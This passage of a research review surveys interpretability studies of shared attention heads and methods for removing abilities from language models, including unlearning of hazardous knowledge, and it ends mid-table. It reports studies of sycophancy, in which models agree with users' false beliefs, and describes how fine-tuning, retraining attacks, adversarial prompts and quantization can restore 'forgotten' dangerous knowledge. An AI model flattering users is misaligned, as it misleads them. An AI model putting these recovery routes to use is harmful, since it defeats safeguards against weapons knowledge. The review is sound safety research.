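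For each prompt, they built one map with the task edit and one without it. They then replaced H2's output with what it would have been if one fact had been different, and used the maps to predict H3's response. Predictions from the map for the current task had 53.6% less squared error than those from the average of the two maps in Gemma, and 5.0% less in Qwen.

In Gemma, the map for the current task had 18% of the error of predicting no change, compared with 39% for the averaged map. In Qwen the figures were 81% and 85%, so neither map did much better than predicting no change. The researchers also had to fit new maps for every prompt. The results are good evidence that H2's effect on H3 depends on the task in Gemma, but the maps can't yet be used to predict what a head will do on a new prompt.

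In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked the models whether two arrows were both present. They then added the same change to H2's output, representing one arrow becoming present, with the other arrow either present or absent. The change could affect the answer only if the other arrow was present. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in that case as when the other arrow was absent in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. In Gemma, however, only one of the two arrows showed this effect after the researchers subtracted the effect of random changes.

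So the same output from a head can have different effects, depending on the state of the layers that receive it. A developer who edits a head and measures the side effects on one task can't assume they will be the same on another.

### Heads that write the name of the task

Other studies have found shared heads whose work stays more constant. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted each head's output into scores for words, as the model does with the final residual stream. On the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the words that head 16.25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised most included "cities" and "towns", rather than "Tokyo". The researchers call such heads lexical task heads because their output describes the task. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, raise the answer's score.

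They compared instructions like this one with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Averaged over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. The definition is fairly loose, since a head qualifies if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of the prompts of that kind.

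A patching test gives stronger evidence. The team averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled them up, and inserted them into the bare prompt "Japan:", which doesn't say what to do. Outputs from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of these heads. The heads therefore carry a task-specific signal that is much the same whether the user gives instructions or examples. They accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

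The same head can write different things for different tasks. When the prompt asks which company makes the Mini E, head 16.25 raises "companies" instead of "cities". Head 13.22 raises "opposite" when the task is to give an antonym and "multiple" when it is to form a plural. Both heads seem to produce a word for what the prompt asks for, so their work is the same across tasks when described generally but differs when described specifically.

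The specific level is more useful for removing an ability, because a developer might be able to remove only the direction that head 16.25 uses for "companies" and leave its work on capitals intact. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### A common core behind copying from context

In contextual entrainment, tokens from earlier in the prompt become more likely even when they don't answer the question. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier work suggested that the heads responsible differ from one kind of fact to another. Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using Llama-3.1-8B and 19 relations, such as a country's capital, an object's colour and an animal's class.

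For each relation, they trained a switch for every attention head to find the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the lead of "Beijing" over "Tokyo". They also ran a search on a mixture of all the relations. They scored each set of heads by dividing the lead it restored by the lead the distracting sentence had removed, so a score of 1 means full recovery.

The heads from the mixed search scored 1.46 on average, slightly more than heads chosen for the relation being tested (1.40). Of the 80 mixed-search heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 narrower searches, but 19 random sets of 80 from the model's 1,024 heads would contain about 63 of them. The overlap with each narrower search is better evidence of a common core, since a search on one relation found about 33 of the 80 heads on average, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that many of the narrower searches found were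 also much more effective as a group, scoring 1.35, compared with 0.08 for rarely found heads.

The effect was partly specific to the relation. Ablating heads found on one relation improved the right answer's lead by 4.72 logits on that relation, 3.16 on related ones and 2.80 on unrelated ones. More than half of the improvement carried over to unrelated facts.

Ablating the common core also did less harm. On ordinary questions without a distracting sentence, the right answer was among the model's top three 82.9% of the time. This figure was 84.1% after ablating the common core, but fell to 78.5% on average after ablating the heads for a single relation, and to 72.3% for the heads found on capitals. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall facts of that kind. This case is encouraging for developers because the shared part is a better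 target than the parts specific to one task.

In a harder test of learning made-up pairings from the prompt, ablating the core left top-one accuracy unchanged but lowered top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%. A score above 1 means that the ablation did more than cancel the distraction. Instead of ablating the heads, the researchers also tried giving them their outputs from the prompt without the distracting sentence, which recovered 60% of the lost lead. The researchers acknowledge that ablation doesn't reveal the algorithm. Eighty heads could include several mechanisms that all favour earlier words.

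### One circuit behind several biases

Copying a distracting word is one way for a prompt to lead a model astray, and following a misleading hint is another. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the prompts were multiple-choice questions with one of four hints towards a wrong option:

- a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
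- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- a worked example that gives the same question a wrong answer

The team looked at questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it. They replaced the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from the prompt without the hint. This restored 69% to 92% of the right answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, over all four hints combined. Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

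The eight heads could still be a mixture, with two handling each kind of hint. To check this, the team chose heads using three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth. These heads restored 81% to 98% of the right answers in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma. This is some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism in any of these studies, because the heads worked on a kind of hint that the team had not used to choose them.

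However, the effect was spread over more heads in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B. Patching the circuit also restored only 15.6% of free-form answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama. Patching random heads in Llama restored up to 5.4%.

The evidence about what each head does is also less clear. Gupta and colleagues call some heads "readers" because they attend to the letter of the hinted option. But without a hint, these heads attended to a given letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model chose that letter, compared with 4% of the questions it answered correctly. So some of their attention reflects the answer the model is about to give, not the hint.

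In another experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, reducing attention to the hint to a tenth of its usual strength in every layer removed 75% of the wrong answers that a misleading hint had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct hint had added. The common job may therefore be to follow hints in general. If so, removing it would remove several biases at once, along with the model's ability to benefit from correct hints.

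### Wrong answers, false statements and opinions

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, may also share heads with judging whether an isolated statement is true. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gave twelve open models prompts such as "I believe the answer is Sydney. Am I correct?" and separate true-or-false questions. For each task, he ranked heads by how much their output differed between wrong and right statements. The two lists of top heads had a median overlap of 67%, ranging from 40% to 87%.

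He then tested whether the tasks use a shared direction. For each task, he subtracted the average activations on right statements from those on wrong ones, and measured the cosine between the two resulting directions. It was between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model. Two random directions in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the similarity is well above chance. But the overlap, measured as the squared cosine, is only 0.18 to 0.66.

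When users stated opinions with no right answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly in the five models tested, but the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (cosine below 0.14). Zeroing the heads that all three tasks shared made Llama-3.3-70B agree with opinions 6.5 percentage points less often, but made Gemma 2 2B slightly more likely to agree. Counting shared heads alone would have suggested that the models handle opinions and factual errors with one mechanism.

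This is evidence that a head can be polysemantic, since it writes in unrelated directions for different tasks. Pandey also looked for shared features with sparse autoencoders in two Gemma and two Llama models. Sycophancy and true-or-false judgement shared 21 to 41 of the 100 features that best distinguished wrong from right statements in each task, where chance would give fewer than one. He compared features layer by layer, so the result doesn't show how many functions any single head has.

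The ablations complicate the claim of a shared circuit. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference, not knowledge. But the model can also judge statements without the heads that rank highest for that task. The heads carry a similar signal in both tasks, but only resisting the user clearly depends on that signal.

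In Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Pandey found the shared heads sufficient but not uniquely necessary. Restoring their outputs from prompts with a correct belief closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, compared with almost nothing for random heads. "Sufficient" is a strong word for an effect of that size. Mean ablation did not cause the expected loss, probably because other heads act as backups. However, removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream had a large effect, raising sycophancy by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

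Training can also change a behaviour while leaving most of the head overlap in place, which behavioural tests alone would not show. Llama-3.3-70B has the same starting weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer final training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5% instead of 39%. Sycophancy and true-or-false judgement still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 in Llama-3.1-70B.

### Checks for a claim of a shared subskill

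A reader can put these questions to any claim that two tasks share a subskill because they share a head:

1. *Does the head's output work in the other task?* Inserting its output from one task into the other should help, and its output from a closely related third task should help less.
2. *Does removing the head hurt both tasks?* A head can rank highly in a task that doesn't need it, and a test on which the model is already guessing can't show a loss.
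3. *Did the researchers test a task that they didn't use to find the head?* If they didn't, a set of heads may be several separate mechanisms added together.
4. *Could the head be passing on a finished answer?* Late heads often respond to whatever decides the output, so a response at the last token is weak evidence of a particular operation.
5. *Is the description specific enough to fail?* "Processes context" fits almost any head. "Follows hints" predicts that removing the head will also make correct hints less useful, which researchers can check.

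## Removing an ability from a trained model and counting the damage

An ablation lasts for one run of the model. To remove an ability permanently, a developer has to change the weights, a process researchers call unlearning. Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains material on which its performance should stay the same. Any loss of abilities that the developer meant to keep is collateral damage.

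### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses and keep the rest of its biology. A careful attempt has five steps:

1. Decide what must go. Write the forget set, and keep some differently worded questions on the same knowledge for testing.
2. Decide what must stay. Include the closest neighbours of the unwanted ability, such as vaccine design and ordinary virology, as well as general text.
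3. Run the method in small steps, and record the loss on both sets after each step.
4. Plot one loss against the other, and compare methods at the same amount of damage.
5. Retrain the edited model briefly, and check whether the ability comes back.

Deciding what to remove is hard because a request like "forget how to make bombs" could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Measuring the damage to related topics separately matters because damage to a small topic barely changes the average. If ordinary virology makes up 0.1% of the general test text, the model's loss on it could double while the average loss rose by only about 0.1%.

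The plot in step 4 is necessary because nearly every method can remove more of the ability if the developer accepts more damage. If one method cuts accuracy on the forget set by 30 points and raises the retain loss by 3%, and another cuts accuracy by 20 points and raises the loss by 0.1%, the developer needs the whole curve for each method to tell which is better.

Step 5 can also mislead if someone retrains the model on the forgotten facts themselves, because a good score afterwards may only mean that the model has learned them again. Deeb and Roger used a better test in 2024, retraining the model on some facts from the field and testing it on others. If the facts left out of the retraining come back, they must still have been in the weights in some form.

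### When losing an ability is the goal

Whether a loss counts as damage depends on what unlearning is meant to achieve. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specific set of training data. If D is the training data and F is the part to forget, the standard is:

Unlearn(model trained on D, F) ≈ model trained on D without F

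Training involves randomness, so unlearning and retraining without the removed data each produce a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning makes the two distributions identical, and approximate unlearning keeps the distance between them below some tolerance.

On this definition, abilities that the model learned from the forgotten data must also be removed. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on another company's worked maths solutions without permission. Making the model fail on those problems would not be enough, because the solutions may have improved its mathematical reasoning generally. Suppose the model solves 60% of new maths problems, and a model trained without the solutions would solve 45%. A method that leaves the score at 58% has removed too little, and one that lowers it to 30% has removed too much. Using a retain set to reward high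 maths scores would favour methods that remove too little.

The same standard can also be too weak for safety work. If the textbooks left in the training data are enough for a model to work out how to make a dangerous virus, the retrained model could do so too, and unlearning in this sense would leave the ability in place. Yoon and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to remove such abilities, but would call the removal suppression, editing or alignment rather than unlearning, depending on the method.

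One objection to this definition is that nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every deletion request. The reply is that the expense doesn't change what the term means, and that researchers can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before the data was added. The definition suits deletion requests over privacy or copyright. For dangerous abilities, a developer needs a behavioural target instead, but should still use the tests proposed with the definition to check whether a removed ability survives in other tasks or returns after further training.

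### Cutting weight directions that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a model's verbatim recitation of training data without listing the passages it had memorised.

One method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage is easily disrupted, so its loss curves steeply in the directions that store it. But each passage depends on different directions, so this curvature mostly disappears when averaged over many texts. In directions that many texts use, the curvature adds up. The average curvature is therefore low in the directions that store memorised passages and high in the shared ones.

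Computing the full curvature of a large model is impossible in practice, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W in an MLP block, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and computed two averages:

A = average of a·aᵀ

G = average of g·gᵀ

Here a is the vector of activations entering W, and g is the gradient of the loss at W's output. The eigenvectors of A, written vⱼ, are the main directions along which the inputs are spread, and the eigenvalues μⱼ give the size of the spread. The eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of G do the same for the gradients. Each pair of an output direction and an input direction is one direction in weight space, with an estimated curvature of λᵢ × μⱼ. The matrix uses that pair with strength:

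Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The edit ranks the pairs by curvature, keeps the highest until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets the strength of the others to zero. Suppose the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 2. Multiplying each λ by each μ gives four curvatures, 12, 8, 3 and 2, for a total of 25. To keep at least 60% of the total, or 15, the edit keeps the first two pairs, which add up to 20, and deletes the others.

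Merullo and colleagues applied this edit, with a 60% threshold, to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the team had not used to tune the edit, the figure fell to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a rival method that trains on a forget set of memorised passages, reached 6.0% on the training passages, but the model could still continue 60.0% of the quotations. The two methods had a similar effect on ordinary text, raising perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit and to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet.

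The side effects were very uneven. The table shows accuracy in per cent on a selection of tests.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Hard maths exam | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
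| Hard computer science exam | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Spotting formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 45.2 |

Across a wider set of tests, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source. It kept 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory and 66% to 74% on maths. On one word problem, it set out the same steps as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260.

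Averaging across tasks would have hidden most of this damage. Across 27 reasoning tasks, including the arithmetic, counting and logic tasks in the table, the curvature edit lowered average accuracy by only 2.4 points and BalancedSubnet by 3.6. BalancedSubnet did much less harm to arithmetic and recalled facts than the curvature edit, but when given a memorised passage it sometimes just repeated a single word.

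Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall use narrow, specialised weight directions, while logical reasoning uses directions that many tasks share. This would fit the narrow lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would also explain why the model kept common facts but lost rare ones. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. But the team acknowledges that low curvature could also indicate precise, sophisticated machinery that the model rarely uses.

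A developer may be able to predict the damage from each task's activations. The team measured how strongly these line up with the flattest half of the directions, compared with the most curved tenth. The tasks damaged were those that lined up more with the flat half, such as simple sums.

The edit doesn't fully delete the memorised text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of text the model recited correctly rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

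### From scrambling representations to sparing the shared ones

The standard baseline for removing dangerous knowledge has been representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Researchers introduced it in 2024 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction, while its activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values. This leaves the later layers without useful information about the hazardous topic. Circuit Breakers, another 2024 method, pushes the activations away from their original direction instead of towards a random one.

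Yoon and colleagues call methods of this type obfuscation, because they make the model unreliable on a topic instead of making it resemble a model that never learned the topic. Researchers have since used fine-tuning, adversarial prompts or a few examples in the prompt to recover knowledge that many different unlearning methods were meant to remove.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that shared representations explain both why unlearning damages other abilities and why it is easily reversed. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" to "The capital of France is" by forgetting the fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that "is" calls for an answer. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared the weight changes for unlearning this fact with those for unlearning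 other facts. From the similarity, they estimated that unlearning the Paris fact would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself, and "Salt contains sodium" about 10% as strongly.

Damage to a shared concept would also explain why unlearning can be reversed. If unlearning breaks the model's general notion of a capital, any later training on capitals will repair it, and the model will again name Paris as the capital of France, even if that training never mentions France.

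Their remedy is to clean the weight update before applying it. The update to a weight matrix is roughly the gradient at its output multiplied by the activations at its input. CIR removes the most common content from both. For the activations, the steps are:

a′ = a − (a · m) m

a_clean = a′ − Σ (a′ · PCᵢ) PCᵢ, summed over i = 1 to 24

Here m is the direction of the average activation, and the PCs are the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most between texts. The method removes 36 such components from the gradients, and what remains should be specific to the fact. Training then pushes the outputs of the MLP blocks in the chosen layers away from their original values on the forget set.

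Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped it as soon as the loss on general text rose by 0.1%. They allowed a 3% rise for two rival methods, Circuit Breakers and gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set), because neither achieved much under the stricter limit. They then retrained each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. After this retraining attack, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

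Those ratios are large mostly because the rivals barely lowered accuracy after the attack. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the best rival lowered it by at most 1.25 points. The claim of 30 times less disruption is the ratio of the two stopping limits. A variant of CIR with no retain-set training left accuracy after the attack at 51% on biology and 41% on cyber security. The comparison did not include RMU.

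The evidence about reversal comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining attack. The attack restored accuracy at most to the level the model had reached when the retain loss crossed 0.1%, which supports the advice to stop early. But the researchers found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest one for which this pattern held, so it needs confirmation on other models and data. The pattern also doesn't show that shared representations are the cause, since large weight changes may be easier to undo for other reasons.

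The curvature edit raised the loss on ordinary text by about 6%, roughly 60 times this limit, although the model and the text were different. If the pattern applied there too, much of the recitation would be easy to bring back.

CIR's main test of damage was the loss on general text, which would barely rise even if the model forgot much of its ordinary virology. CIR also assumes that common content is harmless. This is reasonable for separate facts, but Sondej and Yang point out that tendencies such as deception may rely on representations that are common across texts. An ability that consists largely of shared operations would pose the same problem, because CIR would protect those operations and leave most of the ability intact.

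Unlearning the fact in English appeared to carry over about half as strongly to German and Spanish, but only 16% as strongly to Russian and 4% to Portuguese. The researchers conclude that developers would have to unlearn a fact in each language, whereas the shared multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that deleting it in English might weaken it in other languages too. The two findings aren't in direct conflict, because the Llama model is far smaller and the measure compares weight updates instead of features.

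### Does it help to know where an ability sits?

Finding the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and editing only those may not reduce the damage. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) recount in *LACUNA* that, in experiments by Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025), the success of an edit did not depend on whether it targeted the weights that localisation methods had picked out. Either location doesn't matter, or the methods find the wrong places. To tell which, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is.

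LACUNA provides such models. It takes 1,200 synthetic profiles, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing collection and splits them into six groups. It then continues training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of these profiles and ordinary text. During training on a profile, only a random 5% of the eligible weights can change, with a different 5% for each group. Three groups form the forget set and three the retain set, so the facts to forget and the facts to keep are stored in different weights.

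The team used AUC to measure how well each unlearning method found the right weights. AUC is the probability that a random weight from the true location shows more signs of targeted editing than a random weight from elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The team tried several ways of detecting these signs and used the most favourable one for each method.

The comparison covers three existing methods and an oracle, which applies gradient difference only to the correct weights. AlphaEdit rewrites matrices in selected MLP blocks, MemFlex updates only the modules where the gradients from the forget and retain data point in different directions, and SimNPO trains the model to give the forgotten answers a low probability. In the table of results for email addresses, the first two columns give the percentage of tokens in the addresses that the model still predicted correctly. The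 third gives the change in accuracy, in points, on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Model and method | Addresses to forget | Addresses to keep | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
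| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the existing methods, including the two that try to localise the knowledge first, did noticeably better than chance at finding the right weights. SimNPO made the models forget most of the addresses, but it lowered the larger model's general knowledge score by nearly 29 points. The oracle, which used a cruder training objective, lowered it by 1.5 points.

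In the larger model, MemFlex looks as good as the oracle by these measures, but not by the probability given to the addresses it was supposed to keep. That probability fell to 0.0%, compared with 99.9% for the oracle, even though the right tokens still ranked first in every one of those addresses. A developer who checked only the top answer would have missed the damage.

The team then retrained the unlearned models on a separate set of profiles and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten profile. Models unlearned with MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share of the forgotten email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone and driver's licence numbers, though, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. So precise targeting helped a good deal but wasn't always necessary for robust forgetting.

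These results favour the second explanation for the earlier failures, that localisation methods find the wrong places. But they come from models trained to confine each group of facts to known weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in an ordinary model may not have a compact location. The facts to forget and the facts to keep were also always of different types, such as email addresses and phone numbers, because some methods did badly when both were of the same type. A developer who wants to remove one kind of virology knowledge and keep another would have to separate facts of the same type.

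Weight-patching experiments suggested that the parts of a model that carry information to an answer may not be the parts that store it, so identifying a circuit doesn't solve the problem either.

### When other parts take over

Even removing the right component may not remove an ability if the model has another way to do the job, as with the backup heads in the Matthew-and-Robert task. Suppose "Matthew" leads "Robert" by 3 logits, and the main head contributes 2 of them. Removing that head alone would cut the lead to 1, but if the backup heads make up for 70% of the loss, the lead falls only to 2.4, and the model still gives the right answer.

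This kind of redundancy takes effect immediately, without retraining. A developer can also remove the backups, but each may have other functions, so the damage grows, as it did when Han and colleagues ablated more neurons.

A slower kind of takeover needs some further training. Lo and colleagues (2024), cited by Sondej and Yang, found that after researchers ablated the neurons for a concept, the model could quickly relearn it by repurposing neurons with a similar meaning. The developer probably wanted to keep those neurons, since they serve related concepts. Removing every neuron that could be repurposed would also remove knowledge of those related concepts.

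A model may therefore recover after retraining for several reasons. The knowledge may have been intact but blocked, other parts of the model may have taken over, or the model may have learned it afresh. Testing on facts that were not in the retraining data makes relearning a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the other two. Yoon and colleagues recommend running the same test on a model that never saw the forgotten data. If that model improves just as fast, the original model's recovery is weak evidence about what remained in its weights. None of the removals described here included this comparison.

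Quantization, like retraining, can bring knowledge back. It stores a model's weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run, and other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information after applying it. A developer could quantize a model routinely, with no intention of attacking it.

### Whether well-connected facts leak back

Some facts may be harder to remove because they have more connections to the rest of what the model knows. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two subjects: the Harry Potter books and U.S. senators between 2000 and 2010.

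They built a graph for each subject, linking people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links. They then scored each question by the entities it names:

score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n), summed over the entities n in the question

Here freq(n) is how often the question mentions entity n, and hops(n) is n's distance in the graph from the nearest of a few central characters or senators. A question that names one central character and one entity two links away scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

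Before unlearning, the models recalled facts better when the question had a high score, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning, the relationship depended on the method. The method Shah and colleagues call WHP, which trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the specific ones, left a weaker positive correlation, between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected questions leaked more. GA+KL, which directly raises the loss on the forget set while a penalty holds other outputs steady, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected questions leaked less. These results support the claim that entangled facts leak back under WHP but not under GA+KL.

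Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared parameters. If a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, GA+KL changes those weights repeatedly. That is plausible, but they measured connections in texts, not inside the models. Their explanation also suggests that facts to be kept could be damaged if they share those weights, a risk the experiment didn't test.

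They also rewrote questions to raise or lower the score without changing what was asked. Raising the score increased recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but reduced it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Lowering the score reduced recall from 74% to 12% after WHP and increased it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL. They take this as evidence of a causal effect of entanglement. But they raised the score by making implicit references explicit, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. A more specific question is also a better hint, which could explain the gain after WHP, though not the loss after GA+KL.

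The correlations are modest, since even 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in recall, but they are large enough to affect a test of forgetting. A developer who checks a model only with short, vague questions could conclude that WHP had worked, even though naming one more character would bring the answer back.

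## Testing whether sharing causes the damage

Shah and colleagues could only infer that connected facts share weights inside a model, and most evidence about entanglement is similarly indirect. An unlearning experiment combines a model, a choice of data to forget and keep, and a removal method. To test whether shared structure inside the model causes collateral damage, researchers have to vary that structure while keeping the data and the method the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* that earlier studies instead kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the method.

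### Changing the data or the method

Some researchers vary the data by comparing targets that seem more or less entangled with the rest of what a model knows. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) did this with image generators, including SDXL, for which it estimated an entanglement of 0.65 for cats, 0.72 for castles and 0.92 for dogs. After one method had erased each concept, the scores for how well SDXL still drew neighbouring concepts were 90.9, 85.0 and 77.1, respectively. The scores fell as entanglement rose, as predicted, but there are only three concepts, and dogs differ from castles in many other ways, such as how many similar things there are for the erasure to damage.

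Researchers who vary the method usually add something that separates the data to be forgotten from the data to be retained. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a term to two existing methods that pushes the model's representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. Entanglement fell on all three of the paper's measures, and unlearning became easier and more stable. But the extra term may have helped for some other reason, with the separation as a by-product. The same doubt applies to CIR, which removes common content from each weight update.

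### Reserving part of the network for one subject

Wybitul and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to set the amount of entanglement during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGTM as a way to remove knowledge from models. It builds on gradient routing, a 2024 method that masks the training signal so that chosen data changes only a chosen part of the network.

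Both teams trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, and used Wikipedia's own classifier to label each article's topic. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. SGTM then treats the articles in three ways:

| Training text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that change |
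|---|---|---|
| Biology articles (3.7% of tokens) | Active | Reserved part only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Set to zero | Everything else |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Active | All |

On a biology article, the whole network makes the prediction and the backward pass computes all gradients. SGTM then sets the gradients for weights outside the reserved part to zero before the update. The model can therefore use its grammar and general vocabulary to predict the article, but only the reserved part learns from it. The articles in the second row train the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. The third row is for text that may contain unlabeled biology, such as an article about a disease.

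The original version of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations instead of weights. The backward pass works through the activations layer by layer, so a zero there also cuts off the signal to earlier parts of the model and distorts what they learn. The original version also lets biology text change the matrices through which neurons and heads write to the residual stream. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with this version ended with about the same losses that a model trained without the biology articles had reached after 20% of its training.

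### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same articles, using ordinary training first and SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They put the SGTM steps at the end because even a few scattered through training would have separated biology strongly. They left the reserved part in place after training so they could test other removal methods on these models.

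To check that the models really differed, they sampled test passages from pairs of subjects, averaged the final-layer activations over each passage, and scaled the result to length 1. Each subject then forms a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between the clouds.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after mapping them into a space that also reflects their shapes.
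- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into a more entangled group and a more separated one. The separation between biology and its neighbours (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment) grew about two-thirds as much. SGTM had not tried to separate general text from the neighbouring subjects, but they also drifted apart, a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this happened because the neighbouring articles contain unlabelled biology.

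They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while lowering the loss on other text. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. RMU scrambles the activations on biology text. The team tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting, and plotted the rise in loss on general text against the rise in loss on biology.

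The table compares the models at the point where their biology loss had risen by 0.4 nats, which means the probability they gave the right token had fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier value, on a geometric average. It shows how many times more damage the most entangled model suffered than the most separated ones.

| Method | Damage to general text | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
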